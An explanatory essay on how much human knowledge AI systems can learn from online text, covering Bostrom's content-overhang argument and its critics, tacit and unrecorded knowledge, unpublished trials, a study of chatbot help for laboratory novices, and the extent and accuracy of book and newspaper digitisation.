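# How much of human knowledge AI systems can reach through the internet, and what limits their learning from it

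## The claim that an AI could read everything, and the terms needed to assess it

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. Developers train these models on a very large amount of human writing, most of it collected from the web, and many models can also search the web while they work on a question. How much of what people know can they reach this way, and how much more capable would they become if they reached all of it? Popular accounts often suggest that they have already read everything online. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, for example, describes chatbots as trained in part "by reading the entire internet". According to an article in the British magazine Prospect, a primary training material for many models is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from millions of openly accessible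 sites. The archive is large, but it covers only part of the internet, which holds only part of what people know.

### Bostrom's content overhang

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a strong version of the idea in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), several years before chatbots of this kind existed. The chapter deals with the speed of what Bostrom calls the takeoff, the period in which a machine goes from the ability of one ordinary adult to an ability vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. He writes the pace of improvement as a fraction:

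$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence and $dI/dt$ is the rate at which it grows. $O$ is optimisation power, the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to that effort. If $R$ is a constant $k$ and the system does all the work of improving itself, so that $O$ equals $I$, the equation becomes $dI/dt = I/k$ and intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ falls, growth speeds up even if $O$ doesn't increase.

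Bostrom therefore looks for reasons why recalcitrance might fall around the human level. These include better algorithms, more hardware, and content, which means roughly what a system knows as opposed to how cleverly it thinks. To illustrate the role of content, Bostrom imagines a distant descendant of TextRunner, a University of Washington project that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages. The descendant reads about as fast as TextRunner and understands as much as a ten-year-old child. Bostrom grants that building it is probably as hard as building human-level AI in general. It would think faster and remember more than an adult but know much less, so it might solve problems about as well as a person. After spending a few weeks mastering the Library of Congress, it would be "(at least) weakly superintelligent". Bostrom calls such material a content overhang, meaning "pre-made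 content (e.g. the Internet) that becomes available to a system" when it reaches the human level.

On Bostrom's account, content makes recalcitrance low provided that the AI reached human level without access to the material or without the ability to digest it.

The best-known objection appears in an October 2014 thread titled *Superintelligence 6* on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, where a reading group discussed the chapter. One participant asked why anyone would own a fast-reading, human-level system that "hadn't already read most of the internet" while it was still a poor reader and getting better. The participant argued that developers use whatever improves their systems, and that reading text does not seem to require human-level intelligence before it becomes useful. An AI that appeared fully formed would have huge reserves of text and cheap hardware to draw on, but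 by the time an AI arrives in the ordinary way, its developers would have used up most of both. Another comment in the thread pointed out that such overhangs happen only once, since a library can lower recalcitrance only until the system has absorbed it.

Another commenter in the thread tried to defend the overhang argument in two ways. The first was that the ability to use the material might jump, perhaps because systems below human level cannot read at all, or because the correct algorithm does nothing useful until it suddenly works. The commenter acknowledged that the overhang does not explain such a jump, which would need a separate explanation. The second was that a human-level system could earn or steal resources its makers never had. The commenter thought this might matter for a few people working in a basement, but much less for a large government project.

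A later essay, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), grants that a finished system might read very quickly but argues that this does not determine the speed of a takeoff, which depends on the time between one version of an AI and the next, more capable version. Researchers do not know how to build the system in Bostrom's example, and its reading speed does not affect how long they will take to find out. This objection is fair, but Bostrom's takeoff starts only once the human-level system exists, so it applies more to the period before that point than to what follows. A commenter on the essay added that data about a world without the AI in it might help the AI less than data from its own actions. A member of the 2014 group had made a similar point about people, saying that reading gives theoretical knowledge and that real learning comes from practice and setbacks.

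Language models plainly fail the access half of Bostrom's condition, since their developers give them the text at the start, before they can do anything useful with it. The digestion half is harder to dismiss. In an OECD essay on machines that read scientific papers, Dunietz argues that reading involves more than one capability. The systems of the time were excellent at picking out the names of chemicals in a paper, only moderately reliable at extracting statements about those chemicals, and far from able to explain why a scientist had chosen one chemical over plausible alternatives. Models have improved since, but the gradation is still useful. If reading comes in degrees, a system may learn a paper's vocabulary but miss its reasoning, so some overhang can remain after a first reading. Models would tend to absorb the rest gradually as they improve, rather than in a few decisive weeks in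 the Library of Congress.

How much growth the remaining text could support is something the equation cannot tell anyone. Bostrom himself calls it qualitative, and Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that it comes with no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. Benthall also works out what happens if recalcitrance rises with intelligence instead of staying flat:

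$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

The terms with $\alpha$ grow along with the system and the terms with $\beta$ do not. As $I$ becomes large, the rate settles towards the constant $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$, so intelligence grows in a straight line and nothing explodes. Text could plausibly behave like this, with common knowledge easy to pick up and each further gain depending on rarer and more scattered documents. (Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance; the chapter has it rising again in several places once the easy improvements run out.)

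Benthall then treats intelligence as skill at prediction and asks how a system could improve it. The accuracy and speed of its calculations both run into hard limits, and it cannot intelligently correct its starting assumptions without evidence. The remaining factor is data, for which Benthall finds no upper bound. He lists its recalcitrance as "unknown" because getting more data depends on the world outside the system. He adds that more data is not necessarily better data, since a biased sample can make a system's predictions worse even if it reasons perfectly. His general conclusion, that people should worry less about an intelligence explosion, rests on a very abstract model of an AI. His identification of data's recalcitrance as an unknown is a more solid contribution, and people can investigate that unknown, at least for text.

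### How a language model learns from text

Before training begins, a program splits the text into tokens, the units a model processes. A common short word is usually one token and a rare word several, so a token is about 0.8 of an English word on average. The model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the tokens. The parameters start out random, so the model's output is random at first.

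Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the next word in the document is "Canberra". If the model gave "Canberra" a probability $p$, its penalty is $-\ln p$, which is about 3.0 for a probability of 5% and about 0.5 for a probability of 60%. The training program then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions. It repeats this across the whole training set. Whatever the model learns about Australia is a side effect of many small changes that made such sentences easier to predict, since no step stores the sentences themselves. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a document that names Sydney as the capital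 pushes the parameters towards predicting Sydney.

An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Developers count the computing work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. For the usual kind of model the total is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed. About two of the six operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters that passes once through 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A second epoch over the same text doubles the bill and adds no new documents, though the model may still learn something from the repetition.

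In retrieval, a search program fetches documents when a question is asked and places their text in the model's input alongside the question. Unlike pretraining, this leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so once the text leaves the input, nothing of it remains unless somebody saves it. Retrieval can supply last week's news or an exact figure from an obscure table, which pretraining often cannot. But the system has to search for the right thing, and it interprets what it finds with the abilities it gained in training, so a model that never learned organic chemistry will get little from fetching a chemistry paper.

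Bostrom's scenario needs something closer to the first process, because his system masters the library and becomes more capable at everything the library bears on. He also notes that this requires a large memory, since there is little point in reading a whole library if the system forgets the early volumes before it reaches the later ones. A search tool avoids the memory problem by looking up texts when they are needed instead of retaining them, but for the same reason it does not make the system using it an expert.

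### From a person's knowledge to a model's ability

Knowledge can be lost at any of several steps between a person knowing something and a model being able to use it. Suppose an engineer spent the 1960s drilling wells in one valley and could tell from the sound and feel of the drill when the rock was about to change. Her reports give depths and rock types but don't mention the sound, because nobody asked and she might have found it hard to describe. Her skill is an example of tacit knowledge, which is lost at the start because it never gets into a document.

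The reports then sit in a county archive until someone scans them. A scan may be only a picture of a page, and a program cannot process the words until software has converted the picture into text, making some errors. If the archive puts the files online, a crawler (a program that visits web pages automatically and saves copies) still has to find them and have permission to take them. AI companies then discard most of what they collect, and a filter built to remove gibberish may well remove a badly scanned table of depths.

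If a report on a valley's wells gets into the training data, the model processes it perhaps once, among trillions of other tokens. The model might retain that wells in such valleys tend to be deep but lose the figure for this one. A system with a search tool could still find the figure, provided the tool covers the place where the report is stored and the system searches for it. A person or the system then has to check the report, since a survey from 1985 may have corrected the depths. The report might be most valuable when combined with a geology paper about the next valley to reach a conclusion that neither document contains.

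An AI system's use of human knowledge depends on several separate steps: writing the knowledge down, digitising, collecting, filtering, retaining, finding, checking and combining it. A system need not complete them all in that order. For example, a search tool can find a document that was not in the training set, but it cannot recover something that was never recorded, such as the sound of the drill.

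### Why there is no percentage

No figure exists for the share of human knowledge that is online, and more surveys alone would not produce one.

A token count measures the amount of text, which is only loosely related to the amount of knowledge in it. Suppose a collection has ten documents of equal length, nine of them copies of one recipe and the tenth the only surviving account of how to repair a certain kind of loom. Deleting the tenth would reduce the token count by 10%, but it would remove half of the distinct documents and everything the collection held about looms. The web is full of copies, and even after exact duplicates are removed, the same facts recur in paraphrases, summaries and translations. Information theory offers a more refined measure, the length of the shortest description from which the text could be rebuilt. Copies add little to this length, but it is greatest for strings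 of random characters, which cannot be shortened and teach nobody anything.

One could instead count facts, written in the form "Canberra, capital of, Australia". This works for capitals but badly for knowing why a proof succeeds or how to calm a frightened horse. Even a simple historical event can count as one fact or fifty, depending on how finely someone divides it.

The denominator, the total amount of human knowledge, is even harder to define. It could include or exclude what each person knows about their own kitchen and the methods that a company keeps to itself. If a million nurses know how to find a vein, that could count as one piece of knowledge or a million slightly different ones. Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a measurement error. Someone who counts only published theorems will conclude that nearly everything is online, while someone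 who counts everything that anyone remembers will conclude that almost nothing is.

Intelligence, which the added knowledge is supposed to increase, is also hard to measure. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer is twice as smart if it calculates twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by some fixed amount if it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. Another suggested measuring economically useful output, and a third replied that economic value is a poor guide to intellectual achievement. Without an agreed measure, it makes little sense to ask how much another tenth of human knowledge would increase a system's intelligence.

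Tokens are still the right unit for the narrower question of whether developers will run short of text. Jones (2025), in *The AI Revolution Is Running Out of Data. What Can Researchers Do?*, reports an estimate that usable internet text grows by less than 10% a year while training sets more than double, so that the two would be the same size around 2028. Other steps have their own measures, such as the share of printed books that have been scanned or the share of tested facts that a model recalls. Multiplying such shares together would give a misleading total, such as about 17% for eight steps that each kept 80%, because the unit changes from books to pages to facts and the losses are not random. For example, a filter that drops badly scanned pages removes far more from old books than from new ones, and the old books may be the ones whose contents exist nowhere else.

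## Knowledge that was never written down

Much of what people know is never recorded. Some skills are hard to put into words, even for the people who have mastered them. Other knowledge would be easy to write down, but nobody has bothered. Many communities pass on what they know by speech, and researchers sometimes withhold their results or throw them away. The reason matters in practice because writing could quickly preserve some of this knowledge but could not preserve the rest.

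### Polanyi's argument

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others, or even a million, but usually cannot say how. A description such as a long nose and grey eyes would also fit many strangers.

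The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, made a similar case about algebra. A pupil can memorise rules such as changing a term's sign when it moves to the other side of an equation. But the pupil also has to know that $x$ means the same in chalk as in print, that a capital $X$ may mean something else, and that $x$ can be a weight in one problem and a length in the next. Collins argued that a list of such rules would grow into a list of every past use of $x$, and the pupil still couldn't learn from it how to use $x$ next time. He concluded that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to formulate.

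Both arguments are about what people can put into words. They don't settle whether a learner could pick up the same ability from examples.

### The laser that nobody built from papers alone

Collins's main evidence came from physicists who were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could put one together in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later visited the five North American laboratories that the technique had come from.

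Several people he spoke to had tried using written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked there. Even visits often failed at first, because the people with working lasers did not fully understand why they worked. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be extremely accurate. A second found the shape impossible to make. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a fourth had used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

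Collins gave another example in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone building a laser from only the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. A person who had seen a working laser would instead build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the top electrode.

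Scientists deliberately withheld some of this knowledge. One told Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that its articles proved the laboratory had done the work without enabling anyone else to do it.

The study covers one device at an early stage. Collins did not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible, since a laboratory might reinvent it independently. He also noted a later article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

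### Unrecorded or unrecordable

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins later gave a more modest reading of the laser study, which is often taken as proof that science depends on knowledge nobody can express. He divides tacit knowledge into three kinds and says that much of what the laser builders lacked was of the simplest kind, which he calls relational. This knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. The capacitor and the banister rail fit this description well, since a sentence about each would have been enough.

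Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle make it explicit by working out what a rider's body does to stay upright, but most people could study the mechanics of balance for a month and still fall off. He uses "collective tacit knowledge" for knowledge that depends on living in a society and sharing its standards. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but he thinks it cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit with present science, though he doesn't rule out that one could be found.

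*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a single experiment that involved several of these difficulties. Physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an exceptionally long time once they start. Laboratories in the West failed to match the measurement for about 20 years. A Glasgow group matched it in June 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Moscow physicist.

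The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread, and friction against the thread can spoil the reading. Some of what the Glasgow team learned would have fitted easily into a paper, such as using a very short thread and not wasting hours pumping out the last of the air for a trial run. The Russians had even written in their book that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touches the crystal, but it was much harder to say how much fat. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear, and an experimenter judged the result by looking at the band of grease on the crystal.

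The most valuable lesson the Glasgow physicists learned from their visitor was patience. They used to accept a reading after a morning of similar results, while the visitor would keep making tiny changes for days. Collins suggested that papers could convey some of this by stating how many attempts the first success took and how many a new measurement takes now. This is a good suggestion because it turns part of a skill that seems impossible to put into words into a number. It also shows why AI companies might pay experts to write down what they know. But nobody has measured how much tacit knowledge could be captured this way, and the laser and sapphire studies can't be used to estimate a percentage.

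### Knowledge passed on by speech

Experts also settle many questions in conversation. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) draws on a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a paper from the fringe of their field. They had relied largely on judgement they developed by talking within a closed group. A model that has only the written literature has the fringe paper but not the conversations behind that judgement, so its understanding of a subject is least reliable while experts are still forming their views.

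Collins and Thorne add that models catch up on a topic once people write about it. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, but about a year later models were solving it. Collins and Thorne credit new human writing or manual corrections, not better reasoning. That is hard to establish from outside, since the models changed over the same period, but their point about speech doesn't depend on it. If experts eventually publish what they have been saying to each other, models can still learn it, only later.

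Knowledge that nobody writes down can be lost permanently. Aeon's *Holes in the web* describes an Indian architect who hoped to learn how to make a particular limestone-based brick, but the last craftsman who knew the method died before the architect could learn it. In Bengaluru, the Neeruganti community managed a chain of connected lakes for centuries, sharing out the water and advising farmers on what to plant. People now restoring the lakes consult the community's elders because the knowledge exists only in oral form.

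Cámara-Leret and Bascompte (2021) studied medicinal plants in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. According to Aeon, more than 75% of the 12,495 plant uses they counted were unique to one local language. *The forest of knowledge under global change* covers 76,390 reports of native Amazonian plants in the literature. Of these, 57% came from 156 Indigenous languages, and 56% of those languages are under threat.

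These numbers show how few communities hold each piece of knowledge, and so how easily unrecorded knowledge could vanish. They don't measure how much remains unwritten, because researchers can count a plant use only after someone has recorded it. A use recorded in an English-language botany paper may already be in a training set. The numbers also don't show that the plants work as medicines. The Amazonian study assumes that when a language is lost, everything its speakers know about plants is lost too, which it describes as a worst case.

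Loss of language and loss of practical knowledge do seem to go together, though not at the same pace. In *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*, researchers tested students on local birds and traditional uses of plants, and the students with stronger indigenous language skills knew more. Most of the plant and animal names had no established translation. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* describes villages in southern Italy where people first stopped gathering the plants, then forgot the detailed procedures for using them, and kept the names longest. A dictionary compiled at that last stage could give a model the word for a plant without explaining how to prepare it.

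### Results that researchers withheld or discarded

An unpublished clinical trial is a simpler case, because somebody usually has the results in a file. A journal search will miss such trials, so a good count has to start from the trials that were approved. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* covers 347 trials that received ethical approval in 2016 in the UK, Switzerland, Germany and Canada. About 71 of them (20.5%) made no results available. Investigators stopped 31.1% of the trials early, mostly because they could not recruit enough patients, and never publicly registered 5.8%. Industry-sponsored trials were more likely to make results available, often by posting them in a register.

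Other samples give higher figures. Vorland, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Publication of Results of Registered Trials With Published Study Protocols, 2011-2022*, examined 308 trials with published protocols and estimated that about 36% had not published their main results. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, summarising older research, puts the unpublished share at half. The studies cover different sets of trials, and the estimates also depend on whether a register entry counts as publication. A fifth is the lowest of the three estimates, and it comes from a field with unusually strict registration rules.

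According to the same summary of older research, trials with positive outcomes are twice as likely to be published as other trials. Suppose investigators run 100 trials, 40 with positive results and 60 with negative results. If they publish 80% of the positive results and 40% of the negative ones, journals will contain 32 positive trials and 24 negative ones, and the treatments will appear to succeed 57% of the time instead of 40%. A model trained on the journals would learn the inflated rate, and reading them more carefully would not recover the missing trials. Statistical methods can sometimes detect that results are missing, but not what each missing trial found.

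### A trial with novices at the bench

If written knowledge is not enough to give someone practical skill, a beginner with a very knowledgeable chatbot should still struggle in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a set of biology procedures without human guidance. Half could use only the ordinary web, including YouTube, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time.

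Only 5.2% of participants with models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models may have helped with parts of the work. For example, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Because far fewer people completed the core sequence than they had planned for, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing it.

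The result is reasonable evidence that access to text, video and a chatbot does not quickly turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because on one task the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, which is a planning error rather than a lack of manual skill. Participants also did better than expected at growing cells, even without models, although experts had thought people learned this skill from a mentor. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells conveys more than reading about it.

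Both groups in the trial also had access to the web, and only one had access to models, so the trial cannot show how much participants learned from the web itself. It also cannot show what experienced scientists would gain from the same models, or what beginners would gain from the more capable models released since.

### Learning a practice from its traces

Polanyi's argument is about what people can tell, but a language model learns from examples and does not need anyone to tell it the rules. In the sapphire paper, Collins gave speaking grammatically as an example of knowledge that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models now write grammatical English after training on text, and they handle $x$ in algebra although nobody ever finished listing the rules. Programs also learn to recognise faces from large collections of photographs. AI systems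 can therefore learn an ability that nobody can put into words, as long as people leave enough recorded examples of its use.

A model might also infer an unstated practice from several incomplete accounts. If one laser laboratory had published that it filed its electrodes by hand and another that it used banister rail, a reader of both papers could have concluded that precision hardly mattered. Video can capture steps that nobody thinks to mention, and a camera in the Glasgow laboratory would have recorded the visitor rubbing thread behind his ear. Programmers leave especially good records of their work, because they commonly save each version of a program with a note about the change. A model can learn from the mistakes, corrections and colleagues' objections in these records, most of which would never appear in a manual. This may partly explain why models have come further in programming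 than in laboratory work, although programs are also much easier to test automatically.

How much a model can learn this way depends on what people happen to record. The brick-maker's method left no such traces, and neither does a trial result that stays in a filing cabinet. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it presses. The experimenter checked the grease on the sapphire by eye, but he knew what to look for because he had done the experiment before.

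## How much written material has been digitised

New books and articles nearly always start as computer files, but most older material stays on paper or microfilm until someone scans it and optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the scans into text. Tens of millions of books have been scanned, but the OCR text is often too poor for a program to use.

### How many books there are, and how many Google has scanned

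The usual figure for the number of books in the world is 129,864,880. It comes from *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!* (Taycher, 2010), a post by a software engineer at Google. Google began with close to a billion catalogue records from more than 150 libraries, national catalogues and commercial suppliers. Removing duplicates within each source left about 600 million. A program then grouped records that seemed to describe the same book, giving the most weight to ISBNs and the least to publishers' names, which produced about 210 million groups. Google removed everything that was not printed and bound, such as maps and recordings, leaving 146 million volumes. Subtracting 16 million periodicals and government documents gave the final figure.

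The result is closer to a count of editions than of distinct titles, although people often describe it as a count of titles. Taycher treats each edition of *Hamlet* as a separate book because the forewords and notes differ. A hardback and a paperback of the same text also count as two books. Several pamphlets that a library has bound together count as one.

Google said in 2019 that Google Books contained more than 40 million books in over 400 languages. HathiTrust, a digital library that universities run jointly, had grown to more than 19 million volumes by 2025, according to the California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Membership and Infrastructure*. The two collections overlap too much for their totals to be added together. For example, in one project, five American university libraries contributed books to Google Books between 2023 and 2025, and the same material then went to HathiTrust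 (Price, 2026, *Final Report Available*). The project also shows that library scanning has continued since 2019, so Google's figure is probably a little low by now.

Google's 40 million scanned books are 31% of a world total of 130 million, but the scan count dates from 2019 and the world total from 2010. The blog Educating Silicon estimated in 2024 that the total had reached about 180 million, allowing for up to 4 million new titles a year, including self-published books. Google's scans are 22% of that total.

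Both numbers in the division are uncertain. If a quarter of Google's 40 million were periodicals or second copies of the same edition, the share would fall to about 17%. Counting digital books from other sources would raise it. Educating Silicon puts the largest shadow libraries, which are websites that share books without permission, at 31 million books, mostly recent e-books that Google never had to scan. If none of those overlapped with Google's collection, the combined share would be about 39%. A reasonable answer is therefore between a sixth and two fifths of catalogued books. The share of all books ever written must be lower, because an unknown number disappeared before anyone catalogued them and are missing from Google's count.

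### From books to tokens

Educating Silicon assumes 90,000 words per book and 0.75 words per token, which makes an average book 120,000 tokens long. Google's collection would then come to

$$40{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{90{,}000}{0.75} = 4.8 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

and all 180 million books to about 21 trillion.

In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes from Harvard's library, which Harvard and Google had digitised together from 2006 onwards. The text comes to 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 per volume, twice what Educating Silicon assumes. If the books in Google's collection had the same average length, the collection would hold nearly 10 trillion tokens.

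Part of the difference probably comes from the type of book. A research library has many long legal and scholarly volumes and few thin paperbacks. Text in other languages and text full of recognition errors also break into more tokens per word, so a book with many recognition errors looks longer than it is. The lower figure seems better for books in general, and the higher one for scanned library collections. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that only 3.84% of Harvard's volumes were near-duplicates of another, but the share would be much larger across dozens of libraries that bought the same popular books.

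### Articles, newspapers and archives

For scholarly articles, Educating Silicon starts from an estimate that the web held 114 million English-language papers in 2014. Adding papers in other languages and 4 to 5 million new ones a year gives about 180 million by 2024. At 4,500 words each, they come to roughly 1 trillion tokens, about a fifth of the lower figure for Google Books. Since the estimate began with papers already on the web, it doesn't measure how many exist only in print. Many of the papers are behind paywalls.

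Newspapers have been digitised much less completely. The Boston Public Library has tens of millions of newspaper pages on microfilm and has digitised roughly three million, which is at most about 15%, assuming the total is at least 20 million. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) extracted 16.3 billion tokens from 1.47 million of the library's pages, or about 11,000 tokens a page, compared with about 630 in the Harvard books. At 11,000 tokens a page, another 17 million newspaper pages would contain nearly 190 billion tokens, not far short of Harvard's million books. However, about a third of the newspaper text is advertising, and newspapers often reprinted each other's stories.

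Archival material is even harder to count. Archivists often describe letters, court files and office records by the box instead of one by one, so there is no total number of documents from which to calculate the share digitised. Most of these documents also exist in only one copy, so archives can't rely on each other's scans as libraries can with books.

### How a picture of a page becomes text

The first step in processing the Boston newspapers is layout detection. A small image model draws a box around each article, advertisement or heading, with an average of about 56 boxes per page. Cargnelutti and colleagues trained it on pages that people had marked by hand or corrected. On 153 pages held out for testing, the model found 91% of the boxes, and 93% of those it drew were correct.

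The second step is to recognise the characters in each box. Older OCR programs largely work from the shapes of the characters. Newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes in an image and writes out text one token at a time, as a chatbot does. The model also uses how likely each word is, so it can often read damaged print. For one damaged newspaper advertisement for storage rooms, the older program Tesseract produced "TOR \GE Ste age Revs s", while the vision-language model produced a clean and apparently correct sentence.

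The model does this by guessing, so it can also write words that were never on the page. It can also get stuck repeating one token. Large blocks of dense text make these loops more likely, which is one reason to divide the page into boxes first.

A program then has to put the boxes in reading order. If it reads straight across a page with two columns, it will join half a sentence about a shipwreck to half a sentence about the price of wheat. The Boston system groups boxes into columns and reads each column from top to bottom. On an average page it puts 72% of boxes in exactly the right position. That sounds poor, but one misplaced box shifts the position of every box after it. A fairer measure is Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of boxes:

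$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average of 0.922 means about 96% of pairs are in the right order. The method still can't deal properly with very complex or unusual pages.

The last step is correcting the extracted text. In the Harvard books, the original OCR kept the line breaks and split words of the printed page and often mixed page numbers and running heads into the text. Cargnelutti and colleagues trained a small model to label each line as part of a paragraph, a heading, noise and so on, then used the labels to reassemble the paragraphs. Because the model was right only 71% of the time, they combined it with rules about position and punctuation. Volumes made up mainly of tables, graphs or sheet music remained a problem. A program may read every number in a table correctly but fail to preserve which row and column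 each one belongs to.

### How many errors remain

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the character error rate:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong characters, $D$ the number missing, $I$ the number added and $N$ the number in the correct text. If errors fell at random, an error rate of 1% would leave about 95% of five-letter words intact, and a rate of 6% would leave about 73%.

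Recent systems come close to the first of these on old newspapers. Bourne (2025) used Pixtral 12B, a vision-language model, on an 84,000-page collection of nineteenth-century English newspapers and periodicals. Its median error rate was 1%, a fifth of the next best system's. In a student thesis, Johansson and Waginder gave a small open model extra training on the task and report an error rate of 1.93% for Swedish newspapers printed between 1818 and 1904. They say this is 68.5% lower than the rate for ABBYY FineReader 11, a traditional OCR program, which implies that FineReader's rate was about 6.1%.

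The median error rate can be low even when some pages are transcribed very badly. Cargnelutti and colleagues, citing Bourne, point out that repetition loops on large blocks of text can push the mean error rate far above the median. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) make a related point about eighteenth-century print in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, where they find that an average error rate reveals little about what kind of mistakes a system makes. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues tested both kinds of system on microfilmed documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship. Vision-language models had lower error rates throughout, but the researchers concluded that the comparison was more complicated than those rates suggested.

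The kind of mistake matters for training. A filter can easily spot and remove a string of broken characters, but a fluent sentence with a wrong surname looks like any other. Such an error hardly matters in a novel, but one wrong digit in a table of well depths or drug doses can make the entry useless, and the surrounding words give no clue to the correct digit.

Modern documents have cleaner print but more complicated pages. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), a paper on extracting text from technical reports, cites an overall score of 0.125 for dots.ocr, an earlier version of the vision-language model that read the Boston newspapers. A perfect score is zero. The score also counts mistakes in layout and reading order, so it isn't the share of letters the model gets wrong and can't be compared directly with the newspaper figures.

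Handwriting used to need specialised systems. IWAC's *Optical character recognition (OCR)*, a page from a digital collection on Islam in West Africa, cites 2025 research in which general models outperformed those systems and came close to human quality in a fraction of the time. If this holds across different hands and languages, it will matter most for archives, where much of the material is handwritten. But this general statement is weaker evidence than the measured rates for print, and a model that relies on context could easily misread names and sums in an account book.

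### Reading old scans again

Better software can recover text from existing scans without rescanning the originals. The Boston Public Library gives the example of a 1910 Springfield newspaper report on the funeral of a Mrs Hannan. The old text breaks off in the middle of the clergyman's name and turns the surname of the relative who hosted the funeral into "a eyo". The new text gives both names and includes the place of burial, Hazardville, Connecticut. A family historian searching the old text for either name would have found nothing. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that some scans from Slovenia's national library came with old OCR text so poor that the researchers ran the recognition again.

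Cost is not a serious obstacle for a large company. According to *olmOCR*, a 2025 paper on extracting text from PDF files, reading a million pages with GPT-4o, a commercial model, costs over $6,240. HathiTrust's collection has about 6.2 billion pages, according to an older count by HathiTrust that assumes 350 pages per book. Reading them all at that price would cost roughly $39 million, and smaller models that run on an institution's own machines are much cheaper. A single library would still struggle to pay. Cargnelutti and colleagues estimated that processing the Boston newspapers alone with leading commercial models would have cost between $250,000 and $800,000, which is partly why they used small ones.

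### Text inside PDF files

Much modern writing is already online but in a form that is hard for programs to read. Reports, manuals and scholarly papers are usually PDFs. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) explains that a PDF is essentially a list of drawing instructions, such as where to place each letter and line. It shows what the page looks like but doesn't mark which parts are headings, columns or tables.

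The way to extract text that needs the least computing power is to read the letters directly from the file and guess the structure from their positions. This handles more than ten pages a second on one ordinary processor core, but it fails on scanned pages and has trouble with complex layouts, tables and formulas. For example, $x^2$ can easily come out as "x2", because only the smaller size and slightly higher position of the 2 mark it as an exponent. A second approach finds the blocks on the page first and then extracts each one, which preserves more of the structure but is much slower. A third turns each page into an image and gives it to a vision-language model. This is the best of the three for reading order, tables and formulas, but it needs expensive chips, and its output sometimes includes names, tables or whole pages that aren't in the original.

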